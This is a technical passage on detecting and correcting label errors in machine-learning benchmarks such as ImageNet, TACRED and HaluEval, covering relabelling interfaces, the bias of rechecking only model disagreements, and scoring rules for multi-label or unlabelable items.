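Confidence adds little when many models are available. Guo ranked pictures by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave the original label, then selected the same number of pictures as the strictest screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of those the screen kept, and the two selections shared 77% of their pictures.

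Ranking items by the model's confidence in their labels helps more when an item has many labels, as in a sentence where annotators mark whether each word is part of a name. Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, compared 11 ways to rank sentences in CoNLL-2003, a benchmark for recognising names. The best method ranked each sentence by the label in which the model had the least confidence. With one of their models, it scored 0.44, where a perfect ranking scores 1. Counting the words on which the model disagreed with the labels scored 0.34, and counting the words flagged by confident learning scored 0.31.

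### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also read each item with its label and report probable errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. Five copies of an AI agent flagged 279 of the 1,047 test labels as likely errors. A physician on the team chose seven suspicious items from their own specialty and agreed with the agent on all seven. This is weak evidence that the flags are accurate, because the sample was small and not random. Even if 35% of the flags were false, seven chosen at random would all be right about one time in twenty.

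The physician's check could not measure how many errors the agent had missed. Guo measured this for two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, counting a label as flagged when both rejected it. On random ImageNet pictures, the models flagged 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of their flags were right. On pictures that remained after a failure screen, they flagged 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of their flags were right. On ImageNet-A, they flagged one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified. Because results vary so much between sets of pictures, a team needs to test its reviewing models on items of the same kind that people have already checked.

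Language models cost much less than experts, but using them to choose items for review saves less as errors become more common. About 42% of items had errors in the two logic benchmarks that Brunello and colleagues corrected, so even a model that flagged exactly those items would have spared the reviewers only 58% of the reading.

### One-sided selection

Most of these methods send back items on which a model's prediction differs from the label. As in TACRED, this favours the models, because items on which they match a wrong label are not sent back and still count as correct.

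Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Annotators who make no mistakes recheck only the 160 items on which one model's answer differs from the label.

| Label and model's answer | Items | Points, original key | Points, disagreements rechecked | Points, correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, model right | 810 | 810 | 810 | 810 |
| Correct label, model wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
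| Wrong label, model repeats it | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong label, model gives the true answer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong label, model makes another error | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1,000 | 84% | 89% | 86% |

The annotators correct 70 of the 100 wrong labels, but the score moves further from the truth, from 2 points too low to 3 points too high. Under the original key, the model lost credit for 50 correct answers and gained credit for 30 wrong ones, and these errors partly cancelled. Rechecking only the items where the model disagrees with the key removes the first error and leaves the second. This makes the score worse whenever the model repeats the wrong label more than half as often as it gives the true answer.

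Using one model's disagreements with the labels to choose items also distorts comparisons between models. A second model might have the same counts as the first, but with unrelated answers on the wrongly labelled items. It would give the true answer on about 35 of the 70 corrected items and repeat the wrong label on about 9 of the 30 that are still wrongly labelled. Its new score would be 85.4%, which is 3.6 points below the first model's, even though the two models are equally good.

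Guo's rescoring of ImageNet-Hard shows how large the two effects can be. This benchmark consists of pictures that the model CLIP failed to classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops, about half of which come from ImageNet. According to ReImageNet's annotations, 32% of the pictures from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo first added the categories the annotators had found and kept the original labels as acceptable answers, so scores could only rise. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

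Guo then accepted only the categories that were in the picture, and excluded pictures that contained no ImageNet category. Under these labels, 26% of the same model's errors became correct and 13% of its correct answers became errors. Its accuracy on these pictures rose by about 9 points from the first change and fell by about 8 from the second, going from 64.3% to 65.3% overall. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so there may have been no real gain. If annotators had rechecked only the model's errors, its accuracy would have appeared to rise by the full 9 points.

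### Adding items that models get right

Mixing in control items on which the models match the label fixes this by showing how often models get credit for repeating wrong labels. In the example above, the model matches the label on 840 items. A random fifth of these, 168 items, would contain about 6 of the 30 repeated errors. Each error found represents five, so the estimate is 30 wrongly credited items. Removing that credit lowers the score from 89% to the true 86%, though chance could move the result by about 2 percentage points either way.

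*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI judges, which are models that assess other models' answers. JEV is a cheap service that returns only a verdict with probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra is a much more expensive reasoning model. Both judged 990 items from three benchmarks. RewardBench and JudgeBench ask which of two responses is better, and HaluEval asks whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. The team sent back all 163 items on which at least one judge disagreed with the label, plus 20 controls on which both judges had matched the label.

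A team member reviewed the 183 items without seeing the labels, the judges' verdicts or which items were controls. A language model reviewed them separately, and one of the authors decided the 39 items on which the two reviews differed. The team changed a label only when the final decision clearly contradicted it.

| Benchmark | Items | Reviewed | JEV, original labels | JEV, revised labels | GPT-6, original labels | GPT-6, revised labels |
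|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | 50 | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 91 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| HaluEval | 240 | 42 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 98.3% |

HaluEval's labels changed most. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 of its answers, and the reviewers overturned 24 of those labels. Almost all of those 24 answers had been labelled hallucinated although the evidence supported them. On JudgeBench, both judges had contradicted the label on 15 items, and the reviewers overturned one of those labels, confirmed four and reached no clear decision on ten.

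The reviewers confirmed 18 of the 20 control labels and reached no clear decision on the other two. That is reassuring, but finding no errors among 20 items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, as with TACRED's 20 `no_relation` controls. HaluEval had only six controls, which represented 204 answers. If 10 of those answers were labelled wrongly, both judges' revised scores would be about 4 points too high.

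The comparison between the judges is more reliable than their individual scores. Each HaluEval item has only two possible answers, so when both judges match the label, they have given the same answer and a correction would lower both scores equally. The difference between their scores therefore depends only on the ten items on which they disagreed. JEV matched the original label on six of these, but the reviewers agreed with GPT-6 on eight. Reviewing more controls could lower both scores, but it could not restore JEV's lead.

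## Showing annotators the candidate labels

After choosing which items to relabel, a team must decide what to show annotators with each one. If there are only two or three possible labels, annotators can see them all. But nobody can remember ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and an annotator who forgets that "feather boa" is one of them will not choose it. A list of candidate labels prevents such omissions, but which labels are listed, and how, can influence the answers.

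### The design choices

A longer list of candidate labels is more likely to contain the right one, but it takes longer to read and contains more wrong labels that an annotator might accept. The list can be as short as one label, which the annotator accepts or rejects, or as long as the benchmark's full set of labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, describes a test of human accuracy that used a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Teams that relabel ImageNet or its successors have usually shown between 2 and 20 labels.

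The candidate list normally includes the original label, because annotators cannot confirm a label they do not see. The other candidates mostly come from models, whose top few guesses often include the right answer. But models trained on the same data can all miss the same label, so it helps to add candidates from another source. The list for TACRED, for example, included every relation that fitted the types of the two marked phrases, even if no model had predicted it.

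Putting the most probable label first saves time, but it also shows annotators which label the model ranks highest. Alphabetical or random order removes that cue. Teams can also hide where each label came from, so that annotators do not defer to the original label or to a model. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators review difficult ImageNet pictures a second time, showing them the original label, the labels from the first review and the predictions of two models in random order, without marking the sources. However, hiding a reliable source deprives annotators of useful evidence. Some of ImageNet's animal labels, for instance, come from specialist websites, and a non-expert might do well to trust them.

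Definitions help annotators draw the same boundary between two categories, and example pictures help them recognise an unfamiliar animal, but both can repeat the benchmark's faults. Tsipras and colleagues found that the Wikipedia links for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer" overlapped, so workers could not learn the difference from them. Example pictures can mislead annotators when the labels used to select them are wrong. An annotator who compared a boat with the "canoe" pictures in ImageNet's validation set, for example, would be looking at kayaks.

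Finally, the interface can tick some labels in advance. This saves work when the ticks are usually right, but an annotator who does nothing approves them by default.

### Confirming one proposed label

ImageNet's workers confirmed or rejected one proposed label at a time. They were instructed to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by other objects.

The number of votes per picture depended on the category. Burmese cats might need five workers for a good consensus, while cats in general need far fewer. The team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of pictures from each category, and used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the category given its votes. It then collected votes on each remaining picture until that probability passed a fixed threshold.

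Extra votes correct occasional mistakes, but they don't help when most annotators would accept the same wrong label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Each label seems plausible if the annotator doesn't see the better one beside it.

ImageNet's original quality checks found almost no errors. An independent group verified pictures from 80 categories sampled at each level of detail and judged 99.7% of them correct. The researchers also checked 1,500 test pictures themselves and found 5 errors, the same rate. Yet *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong, although the validation and test pictures came from a random split of the same collection. The paper describes ReImageNet, whose annotators could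 choose among many labels. ReImageNet revised some category definitions, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably arose because the checkers, like the original workers, were judging whether a proposed label fitted.

Tsipras and colleagues call the original question "somewhat leading". When they asked it again with several labels per picture, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the original for nearly 40% of pictures. This was only partly because some pictures contain several objects. Annotators often accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw a single object.

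This comparison may be biased because a picture entered ImageNet only if its original label had received enough votes, and some labels got those votes by luck. Those labels would tend to do worse in a new vote, which would make the other labels look more popular by comparison. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with five annotators per picture instead of nine, which should have made any such bias larger, but the results barely changed.

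### Gathering candidates, then choosing among them

When annotators accept labels too readily, their answers are a poor way to choose the final label but can work well as a filter, because a filter should rarely discard a correct label. Tsipras and colleagues used such answers to filter candidate labels for 10,000 validation images, ten from each category.

1. They took the top five predictions of ten models, from the old AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet-B7, and added the original label. Many predictions overlapped, which left about 14 labels per picture.
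2. They asked the confirmation question about each label separately. Nine annotators saw each grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that contained the object.
3. They shortened the list. The original label always stayed, as did any label that at least half of the annotators had accepted. A label with fewer votes also stayed if it was distant from the original in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet took its categories, because it might name a different object. If fewer than five labels remained, they added the most popular of the others that had any votes. They usually cut longer lists to six.
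4. They showed the remaining labels together to new annotators, nine per picture. These annotators chose one label for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

Only 6,761 pictures needed the last step. In most of the others, the original label had more than twice as many votes as any serious alternative.

In the last step, an annotator who is unsure between two breeds of terrier has to pick one, and different annotators may pick different breeds. If one chooses "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another chooses "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", the picture presumably contains one dog and one ball. The researchers therefore looked for a way to group the labels by object that kept two labels apart if the same annotator had assigned them to different objects. They then gave each object the label chosen most often.

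Tsipras and colleagues report that annotators selected far fewer labels when they chose among several at once, and conclude that the confirmation question itself had caused much of the confusion. But some of the reduction comes from the instructions and would have occurred even if seeing the alternatives had made no difference. The comparison counts the labels that at least two annotators selected, and in the last step each annotator could name only one main object. Nine annotators could therefore give two votes each to at most four labels, whereas in the confirmation task they could all accept every label.

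The quality check in the filtering step could catch annotators who ticked too few pictures, but not those who ticked too many. Each grid contained at least five pictures that already had the label in question in ImageNet. The researchers discarded a grid if the annotator had ticked fewer than 40% of those pictures, so someone who ticked every picture in the grid would pass.

The procedure is also fairly expensive. Annotators earned 20 cents per grid and 8 cents per picture in the last step, or about $12,000 in total for a fifth of the validation set.

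### A shortlist from several models

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the entire validation set and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They started with 19 models that differed in design and training data. For each picture, they listed the original label, every model's top prediction and any other labels that received unusually high scores. This produced an average of 13 labels per picture, which they considered too many.

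To shorten the lists, they had five computer vision experts label 256 pictures. They then tried every combination of the 19 models to find the one whose lists contained the fewest wrong labels while keeping more than 97% of the experts' labels. The best combination had six models.

| | All 19 models | The chosen six |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per picture | 13 | 7.4 |
| Share of listed labels that were right | 14.6% | 28.3% |
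| Share of the experts' labels on the list | – | 97.1% |

The 97.1% probably overstates how many of the correct labels the lists contained. The experts had chosen from labels proposed by the 19 models, so a correct label that no model proposed could not count as missing. Beyer and colleagues also used the same 256 pictures to choose the six models and to test them, which tends to inflate the winning combination's score.

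The team kept the original label without review whenever all the models agreed with it. This halved the work, leaving 24,889 pictures for human raters, but it also preserved any mistake that all the models repeated. The team used WordNet to split lists of more than eight labels into two or more tasks. This presumably keeps similar labels together, so raters can still compare one breed with another.

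In each of the 37,988 tasks, five crowd raters saw a picture with up to eight labels and judged each label separately. They answered yes if they were 95% sure the object was there, no if they were 95% sure it was not, and maybe otherwise. The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each rater makes mistakes. For pictures originally labelled as animals, they counted the original label as a sixth rater because of its links to expert websites. This protects correct labels that the raters cannot judge, but it gives wrong animal labels an extra vote.

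When Beyer and colleagues tried a simple majority vote of the raters, it recovered only 71.8% of the labels that the experts had chosen, although 90.8% of the labels it accepted were right. The candidate lists had left out about 3% of the experts' labels, so the raters must have seen most of the missing ones and failed to accept them, perhaps because the demand for 95% certainty made them cautious. The statistical method did better than the majority vote, and the final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team left out the other 3,163 pictures because they had no label.

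### The original label against one alternative

Northcutt and colleagues reduced the list to the original label and one alternative, with "both" and "neither" as further answers. Workers saw the two labels in random order, so they could not tell which was the original. This question is much less leading than the one in ImageNet's first procedure, because workers have to compare the original label with the strongest known alternative.

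An original label needed the support of at least three of the five workers, so a split vote counted against it. Votes for "both" evidently did not count as support, since items on which most workers chose "both" appear among the errors. If two workers chose the original label, two chose "both" and one chose the alternative, the item would therefore count as an error, even though four of the five thought the original label applied.

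The table gives the results for all ten benchmarks. The third column shows the items that counted as errors, and the next three columns break them down by how the workers voted.

| Benchmark | Flagged items checked | Counted as errors | Majority for the alternative or "neither" | Majority for "both" | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 (15%) | 13 | – | 2 |
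| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 275 | 54 (20%) | 22 | 0 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 355 | 20 | 210 |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 (19%) | 244 | 115 | 99 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 1,721 | 597 | 598 |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) | 1,287 | 20 | 563 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 (88%) | 27 | 12 | 43 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 | – | 552 |
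| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 302 | – | 430 |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 (90%) | – | – | – |

The confirmation rate averaged 51% but varied widely across datasets. Workers kept about four in five of the original labels they reviewed in CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, so they were willing to reject the suggested alternative. The rates also depend on how well the method chose the items, so they do not measure the effect of the interface alone.

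In the nine benchmarks with a breakdown, a majority of workers chose an answer that excludes the original label for only 56% of the errors, and in IMDB for fewer than a quarter. For ImageNet, counting only these errors would lower the confirmed error rate from 5.8% to 3.4% of the validation set. That is probably too strict, because the "no majority" group also includes some clear rejections, such as two votes for the alternative, two for "neither" and one for the original. Northcutt and colleagues' rule is sensible for finding labels that a benchmark should not rely on, but it overcounts the labels that are actually wrong among the items that workers checked.

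Showing workers two candidate labels can also lead them to the wrong correction. One ImageNet picture is labelled "tick", and workers were offered "scorpion" as the alternative. They chose "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. A worker who can see that it is not a tick, but does not know about camel spiders, will naturally choose the label that seems closer.

Experts who judged a sample of the same pictures made this mistake less often. They found errors in almost the same share of flagged pictures as the workers, 41.4% compared with 42.2%. But they accepted the alternative label for only 17.7% of the pictures, compared with 24.7% for the workers, and chose "neither" more often. The experts therefore disagreed with at least 28% of the workers' corrections. The two-label question was much less reliable for choosing the new label than for estimating the number of errors.

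### Twenty candidates and a pre-ticked review

In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) used longer lists of candidate labels than ReaL because they worried that ReaL's lists might omit valid labels. They built a web tool called Multilabelfy and used it to relabel the 10,000 pictures in ImageNetV2.

The candidates were the top 20 predictions of a single model, EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time. The tool showed them in four groups of five, and each label had its synonyms, ten example pictures and a box to tick. Annotators began with one group and could move on to the others if the first did not cover everything they saw. Grouping the labels gives annotators less to read, but an annotator who finds the obvious object in the first group may stop before reaching a label for something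 in the background.

Fourteen annotators worked in pairs, each pair on one of seven batches. A picture was finished if both annotators chose exactly the same labels and these included the original one. The remaining 6,425 pictures went to five annotators with more experience, who had studied ImageNet's known problems and handled 1,285 pictures each. This rule favours the original label, because a third person reviewed any picture for which both annotators rejected that label, even if they agreed on the other labels.

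In the second round, the labels from the first round were already ticked. The reviewer could remove ticks or add labels, and had to record any change in a comment. The comments are useful if somebody later questions a label, but they also make changing the labels more work than leaving them alone. Afterwards, nobody can tell whether the reviewer checked a remaining tick carefully or overlooked it. The team could have reduced the risk of overlooked errors by showing the labels from both annotators without ticks, or measured it by ticking a random sample of wrong labels and counting how many the reviewers removed.

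After the relabelling, 129 pictures still had no label, and two experienced annotators looked into why. About a fifth of the cases they classified were clear pictures for which the list contained no valid label. More than a third needed an expert to distinguish similar categories, and most of the rest showed unusual objects or unusual views. The two annotators then looked at ImageNetV2's own labels for these pictures and agreed with 27% of them, so in those cases the relabelling had lost a label that they considered right.

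### Coverage against influence

A list of candidate labels has good coverage if it contains the right labels, and it influences annotators if they choose labels from it that they would not otherwise have chosen. Some influence is intended, because the list is meant to remind annotators of categories they have forgotten. This influence becomes a problem when it also leads them to accept wrong labels.

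In their first round of relabelling, Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the top 20 predictions for each picture to help them keep the categories in mind. The researchers acknowledge that this may have introduced bias, but report that it prevented many of the omissions found in the original labels. Volkov and colleagues, who extended the work to the full validation set, warn that even optional predictions without a named source "may still nudge" annotators.

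Showing annotators candidate labels can remind them of objects they would otherwise miss, but it can also lead them to accept labels that do not apply. These effects are hard to tell apart from the finished labels because both produce more labels per picture. Anzaku and colleagues found more than one label for 47.9% of the pictures in ImageNetV2, while an earlier study that they cite had estimated 34.4% from a sample. Either effect of showing the 20 candidates could explain the higher figure.

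The cost of a long list depends on how often annotators accept a wrong label. If a share r of the listed labels is right, annotators accept a share a of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted labels that are right = r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × w)

Suppose raters accept 90% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones. On ReaL's figures, r is 0.146 for the lists from all 19 models, and about 75% of the accepted labels would be right. For the lists from the chosen six, r is 0.283, and about 88% of the accepted labels would be right, but these shorter lists lose about 3% of the right labels. The real gain in accuracy would be smaller, because the shorter lists probably lost their least plausible labels first, and raters would seldom have accepted those.

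A wrong label on the candidate list is easier to correct than the omission of the right one. Annotators can reject a wrong candidate, and if one annotator accepts it by mistake, the others may outvote them. If the right label is missing, no annotator can choose it, so collecting more votes does not help. The annotators may even all agree on the same second-best label.

An option such as "neither" reveals a missing label only when nothing on the list fits. If a picture shows a desk and a printer and the list contains only "desk", annotators will tick "desk" and nothing will show that "printer" is missing. To catch such omissions, a team can let annotators search all the labels, or have a few people label a random sample without a list and count how many of their labels the list would have missed. A team can also hide the candidates until the annotator has given a first answer. ReImageNet's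 annotators worked on small groups of related categories, which made it easier to remember the options in each group.

For a benchmark with hundreds of labels, the evidence favours showing annotators a fairly long list of candidates from varied sources, in random order, without revealing where each label came from or selecting any in advance. The choice of candidates should prioritise coverage, because it is easier to remove a wrong label in later checks than to add a missing one. The list should still be short enough for annotators to read in full, either all at once or in groups, with no group skipped. For a benchmark with only a few labels, annotators can see all of them, so models need not suggest candidates.

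| Design | Where it was used | Errors it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one label | Original ImageNet | Annotators accept a plausible wrong label and never consider a better one |
| Filter candidates one by one, then choose among the rest | Tsipras and colleagues | Labels that no model proposed are missing; non-experts guess between similar categories |
| Judge up to eight labels from several models | ReaL | Cautious raters leave out right labels; mistakes that all the models repeat go unreviewed |
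| Compare the original label with one alternative | Northcutt and colleagues | Workers choose the alternative when a third label is right; split votes count as errors |
| Tick any of 20 labels, then review the ticks | Multilabelfy | Reviewers leave wrong ticks in place; labels outside one model's top 20 are missing |
| Choose from all labels that fit a rule, plus models' predictions | TACRED | The right label is missing when the information behind the rule is wrong |
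| Choose from the complete list without suggestions | Test of human accuracy on ImageNet | Annotators overlook categories they have forgotten or do not know |

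## Allowing several labels, no label or "not sure", and scoring the result

Annotators shown several candidate labels at once often find that more than one fits, or that none does. They need instructions on how many labels to choose and what to do when they are unsure. The scoring rule has to match those instructions, because changing the rule can change a score as much as correcting the labels can.

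### When an item needs several labels

An item may contain several things. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture labelled "picket fence" in which the fence stands behind a groom and a gown, which also have ImageNet categories. When Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators for the main object in 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators chose a different object from the one in ImageNet's label for 650 of the pictures.

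One object may also have two names, as with ImageNet's categories "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but Kisel and colleagues found that the pictures in both categories show sunglasses. To save effort, ReImageNet's annotators choose either name, and the two count as equivalent in scoring.

When one category always lies inside another, ReImageNet's annotators enter only the narrower label and the wider one is added automatically. For example, they enter only "agaric" and not "mushroom", because every agaric is a mushroom. They have to add "wool" to a wool cardigan themselves, because some cardigans are made of other materials. They also label parts separately, such as the space bar on a keyboard.

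An item may have two defensible readings. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a shore that could belong to a lake or to the sea. "Lakeshore" and "seashore" are alternatives here, whereas a picture of a desk and a printer contains both objects. An answer key that stores all these labels in one list doesn't record this difference. This doesn't matter when each system gives a single answer, but a system asked to name everything in the picture would be wrong to list both shores.

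Some instructions limit how many labels annotators can choose. Tsipras and colleagues allowed one label per object, so annotators could not record a second interpretation of the same object. In TACRED, annotators could choose up to two labels.

### "None of the classes" and "not sure"

The answer "none of the classes" means that no label fits the item, while "not sure" means that the annotator doesn't know which label, if any, fits. A picture that shows only a chinchilla has no valid ImageNet label, because ImageNet has no chinchilla class, so it needs no further work. If an annotator can't tell the breed of a terrier, the picture still has a valid label, but an expert needs to choose it.

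ReImageNet's annotation tool has a separate button for each answer. An annotator who is not sure can attach one or more possible categories to the object, and the tool marks it in yellow for a later round. Volkov and colleagues told annotators to choose "not sure" whenever they had any doubt, to avoid discarding pictures with a valid label.

ReaL's raters could answer only yes, no or maybe, so the 3,163 pictures that Beyer and colleagues discarded could include both pictures with nothing to label and pictures the raters could not settle. ReImageNet's annotators later found only 1,886 pictures without an object from any ImageNet category. At least 1,277 of the discarded pictures therefore contained something ReImageNet's annotators could label, even if all 1,886 were among those discarded. Discarding such pictures probably makes the benchmark easier.

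Making unsure annotators choose "none" is no better, because the key will then record that no label fits when one does. "Maybe" also needs a definition, since it can mean "I cannot tell" or "both answers are reasonable". A "neither" option beside two candidates, as in the study by Northcutt and colleagues, is narrower than "none" because it rules out two ImageNet categories and leaves 998 open.

### How the instructions set the count

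Volkov and colleagues compared five relabellings of ImageNet's validation set by the share of pictures with more than one label. The highest share is three times the lowest.

| Relabelling | Pictures counted | With several labels | Share | What earned a picture a second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 597 | 11.0% | Most of five workers saw both the original label and the one alternative offered |
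| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 | 7,443 | 14.9% | Raters accepted several candidates; half of the pictures kept their one label without review |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% | Experts accepted several labels from among the models' top predictions |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% | Annotators saw more than one distinct object |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% | Annotators labelled every object they could find, and later every object that stood out |

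The 11.0% is a share of the pictures that an algorithm had flagged as likely errors, not of ImageNet as a whole. Northcutt and colleagues were looking for wrong labels, and a second object could count only if its label was the alternative shown to annotators.

ReaL's figure is low mainly because its raters saw only half of the pictures. Beyer and colleagues put the share at about 29% among the pictures raters did see. This includes pictures of one object with two names, since raters could accept both "laptop" and "notebook".

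Shankar and colleagues spent three months judging every label that any of 72 models had ranked first for a picture, which came to about 4.5 labels per picture. A background object could not be added to the correct labels if no model had ranked it first. Tsipras and colleagues counted objects instead of labels, so two names for the same object did not raise their count, but a car and its wheel counted as two objects.

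ReImageNet's annotators were first told to label everything visible. They found objects only a few dozen pixels wide, such as a minivan below a balloon, which they could recognise only by zooming in and considering the context. The number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the instruction to ask for objects that stand out on first viewing. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to the original instruction.

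The share of pictures with several labels also depends on which categories are included. At an earlier stage of the project, Kisel and colleagues covered 625 categories, leaving out most of the animals that only specialists can tell apart. They found several labels on 37.9% of those pictures. If those labels have not changed since, the share for the remaining 375 categories is about 26%, presumably because a photograph of an animal often shows little else.

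### Scoring against a set of labels

When each picture has only one label, a model can gain points by learning the habits of the people who built the benchmark. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would score about 30% on ImageNet's "desktop computer" category, because most of these pictures also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading models of 2020 scored 71%, so they had evidently learned which of the correct labels ImageNet was likely to use.

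The ImageNet competition's organisers allowed each model five guesses per picture. This helps when a picture contains several objects, but it also means a model doesn't have to tell similar categories apart. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can name all five.

Beyer and colleagues instead gave each model one guess and counted it as correct if it was anywhere in the picture's set of labels. Kisel and colleagues added equivalent names:

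extended set = the annotators' labels + every category name equivalent to one of them

accuracy = items whose prediction is in the extended set / items scored

If "laptop" and "notebook computer" are treated as equivalent, the answer "laptop" is also correct when the annotators chose "notebook computer". Kisel and colleagues applied the same equivalences to the original labels, so points gained by treating two names as one do not count as an improvement from relabelling.

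Adding an accepted label to an example can only raise a model's score or leave it unchanged. Every model that Beyer and colleagues tested scored higher on ReaL than on the original labels, from AlexNet (56.4% to 62.9%) to the best single model (88.4% to 90.6%). The median rise in the study by Shankar and colleagues was 8.9 points. Such a rise can come from second objects, synonyms or the removal of difficult pictures, as well as from corrected errors, so it does not show that the old labels were wrong.

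Scores can fall only if the relabelling also removes labels. The classifier EVA-02 scored 90.1% on the original labels of the 625 categories and 90.0% on the revised ones, but it was right under both sets of labels on only 84.4% of the pictures. The revision therefore changed nearly 6% of its answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. Reporting gains and losses separately would show these changes, which nearly cancel out in the overall score.

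Beyer and colleagues also used a test that extra labels cannot inflate. From the pictures where a model disagreed with the original label, they kept those where exactly one of the two answers was among the picture's ReaL labels, then counted how often it was the model's. The original label was the one included far more often than the answers of early models, but less often than those of the best models of 2020.

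Another version of the rule records uncertain labels separately. TensorFlow distributes the labels from Shankar and colleagues, listing for each picture the labels that experts judged correct, wrong or unclear. Its documentation recommends counting an unclear label as correct and ignoring problematic pictures, including drawings and any picture whose original label was wrong or unclear. Because the ignored pictures are spread unevenly across categories, it also recommends calculating accuracy for each category and then averaging. No model can gain credit from a corrected error under this rule, because the test excludes pictures whose original labels were wrong.

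#### Testing one object at a time

When any of several labels counts as correct, a model can succeed by naming a minor object. On ReImageNet's pictures with several labels, EVA-02 gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time, but its answer matched the largest object only 59% of the time. Pictures with more labels allow more correct answers but are also harder to interpret, and they were not easier overall. EVA-02 scored 91.5% on pictures with one label, 90.7% on those with two and 92.3% on those with six or more.

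Volkov and colleagues made the test strict again by cropping the pictures around single objects, so that a model could no longer succeed by naming something else in the scene. They started from the box that annotators had drawn around each object, left out boxes that overlapped, and expanded each remaining box in all four directions until it was about to touch another. The resulting 38,628 crops each contain exactly one annotated object and cover 82% of the original picture on average.

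EVA-02 scored 77.8% on the crops and 91.4% on full pictures. Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, scored 65.8% and 75.4% respectively. These differences don't measure how generous set scoring is, because cropping removes some of the context and makes each small background object count as much as a large one. A simpler strict test uses only the 31,448 pictures with one label, but it leaves out the crowded scenes.

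#### Correct answers that nobody has judged

Label sets can go out of date. If a new model gives a correct answer that no earlier model gave, nobody has judged that answer, so it counts as wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier made on the labels from Shankar and colleagues. The title refers to a picture labelled "dough" that a model had classified as "bagel".

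In 221 cases the model's answer was new. Five reviewers judged each one and discussed any disagreements. They accepted the answer, or rejected the original label, in 140 cases. One was a yellow car that the model had called a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found photographs of the same kind of taxi in that city.

After rechecking the other mistakes, they concluded that 298 of the 676 mistakes were correct or unclear answers, or resulted from faulty labels. The model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. This check was again one-sided, but it shows that a set-based key needs new reviews as models improve.

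### Items with no valid label

No model can answer an item correctly if none of the benchmark's labels fits it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 images, 50 of which have no valid label, and a model is right on 800 of the other 950.

| Treatment of the 50 images | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 800 / 950 | 84.2% |
| Count every answer as right | 850 / 1,000 | 85.0% |
| Count every answer as wrong | 800 / 1,000 | 80.0% |

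The same research group has used two of these rules. Kisel and colleagues counted such pictures as correct in March 2026, and Volkov and colleagues excluded them in August 2026.

The choice does not change the order of the models, because either all of them get the same number of extra points or none do, but it does change the gaps between their scores. In the March study, 4.3% of the pictures had no valid label. Excluding them would lower GPT-4o from 82.4% to 81.6% and PaliGemma 2 from 47.9% to 45.6%.

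Counting these pictures as right also exaggerates the effect of relabelling, because any answer is now marked correct, whereas a model previously had to match the original label. A model that had matched half of those labels would gain about 2 points from this change alone. Volkov and colleagues avoided this by excluding the same pictures from both scores. Where systems can answer "none", as with `no_relation` in TACRED, such items can stay in the benchmark and be scored as usual.

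### Keeping the votes instead of one label

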